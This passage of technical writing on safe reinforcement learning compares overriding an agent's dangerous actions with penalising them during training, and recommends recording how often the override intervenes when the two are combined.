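The case for overriding is strongest during training. An override can stop a dangerous action as soon as the danger critic is accurate, even if the actor has learned nothing yet. A penalty has to change the actor first, which can take many updates, and at the fork the agent keeps taking the short route if the penalty weight is below 5/3. An override also adds no penalty to the reward critic or the task gradient, so the designer has no penalty weight to tune.

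Overriding the actor leaves the finished agent dependent on the override. The danger critic has to run at every step and stay accurate in conditions that may differ from training, and a safe alternative has to exist when it flags an action as dangerous. A penalised actor can run alone because it has learned to make dangerous actions less likely. This is useful on a machine with little computing power, or where a failed sensor could disable the override. The penalty doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe, though, and the actor can learn the danger critic's errors during training.

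The two approaches also work together, as in SQRL and the penalised projection methods. The penalty trains the actor to propose safer actions, and the override catches the dangerous proposals that remain. A designer who combines them should record how often the override intervenes as well as how many catastrophes occur, because a reliable override can keep catastrophes at zero while the actor still proposes dangerous actions at every step.
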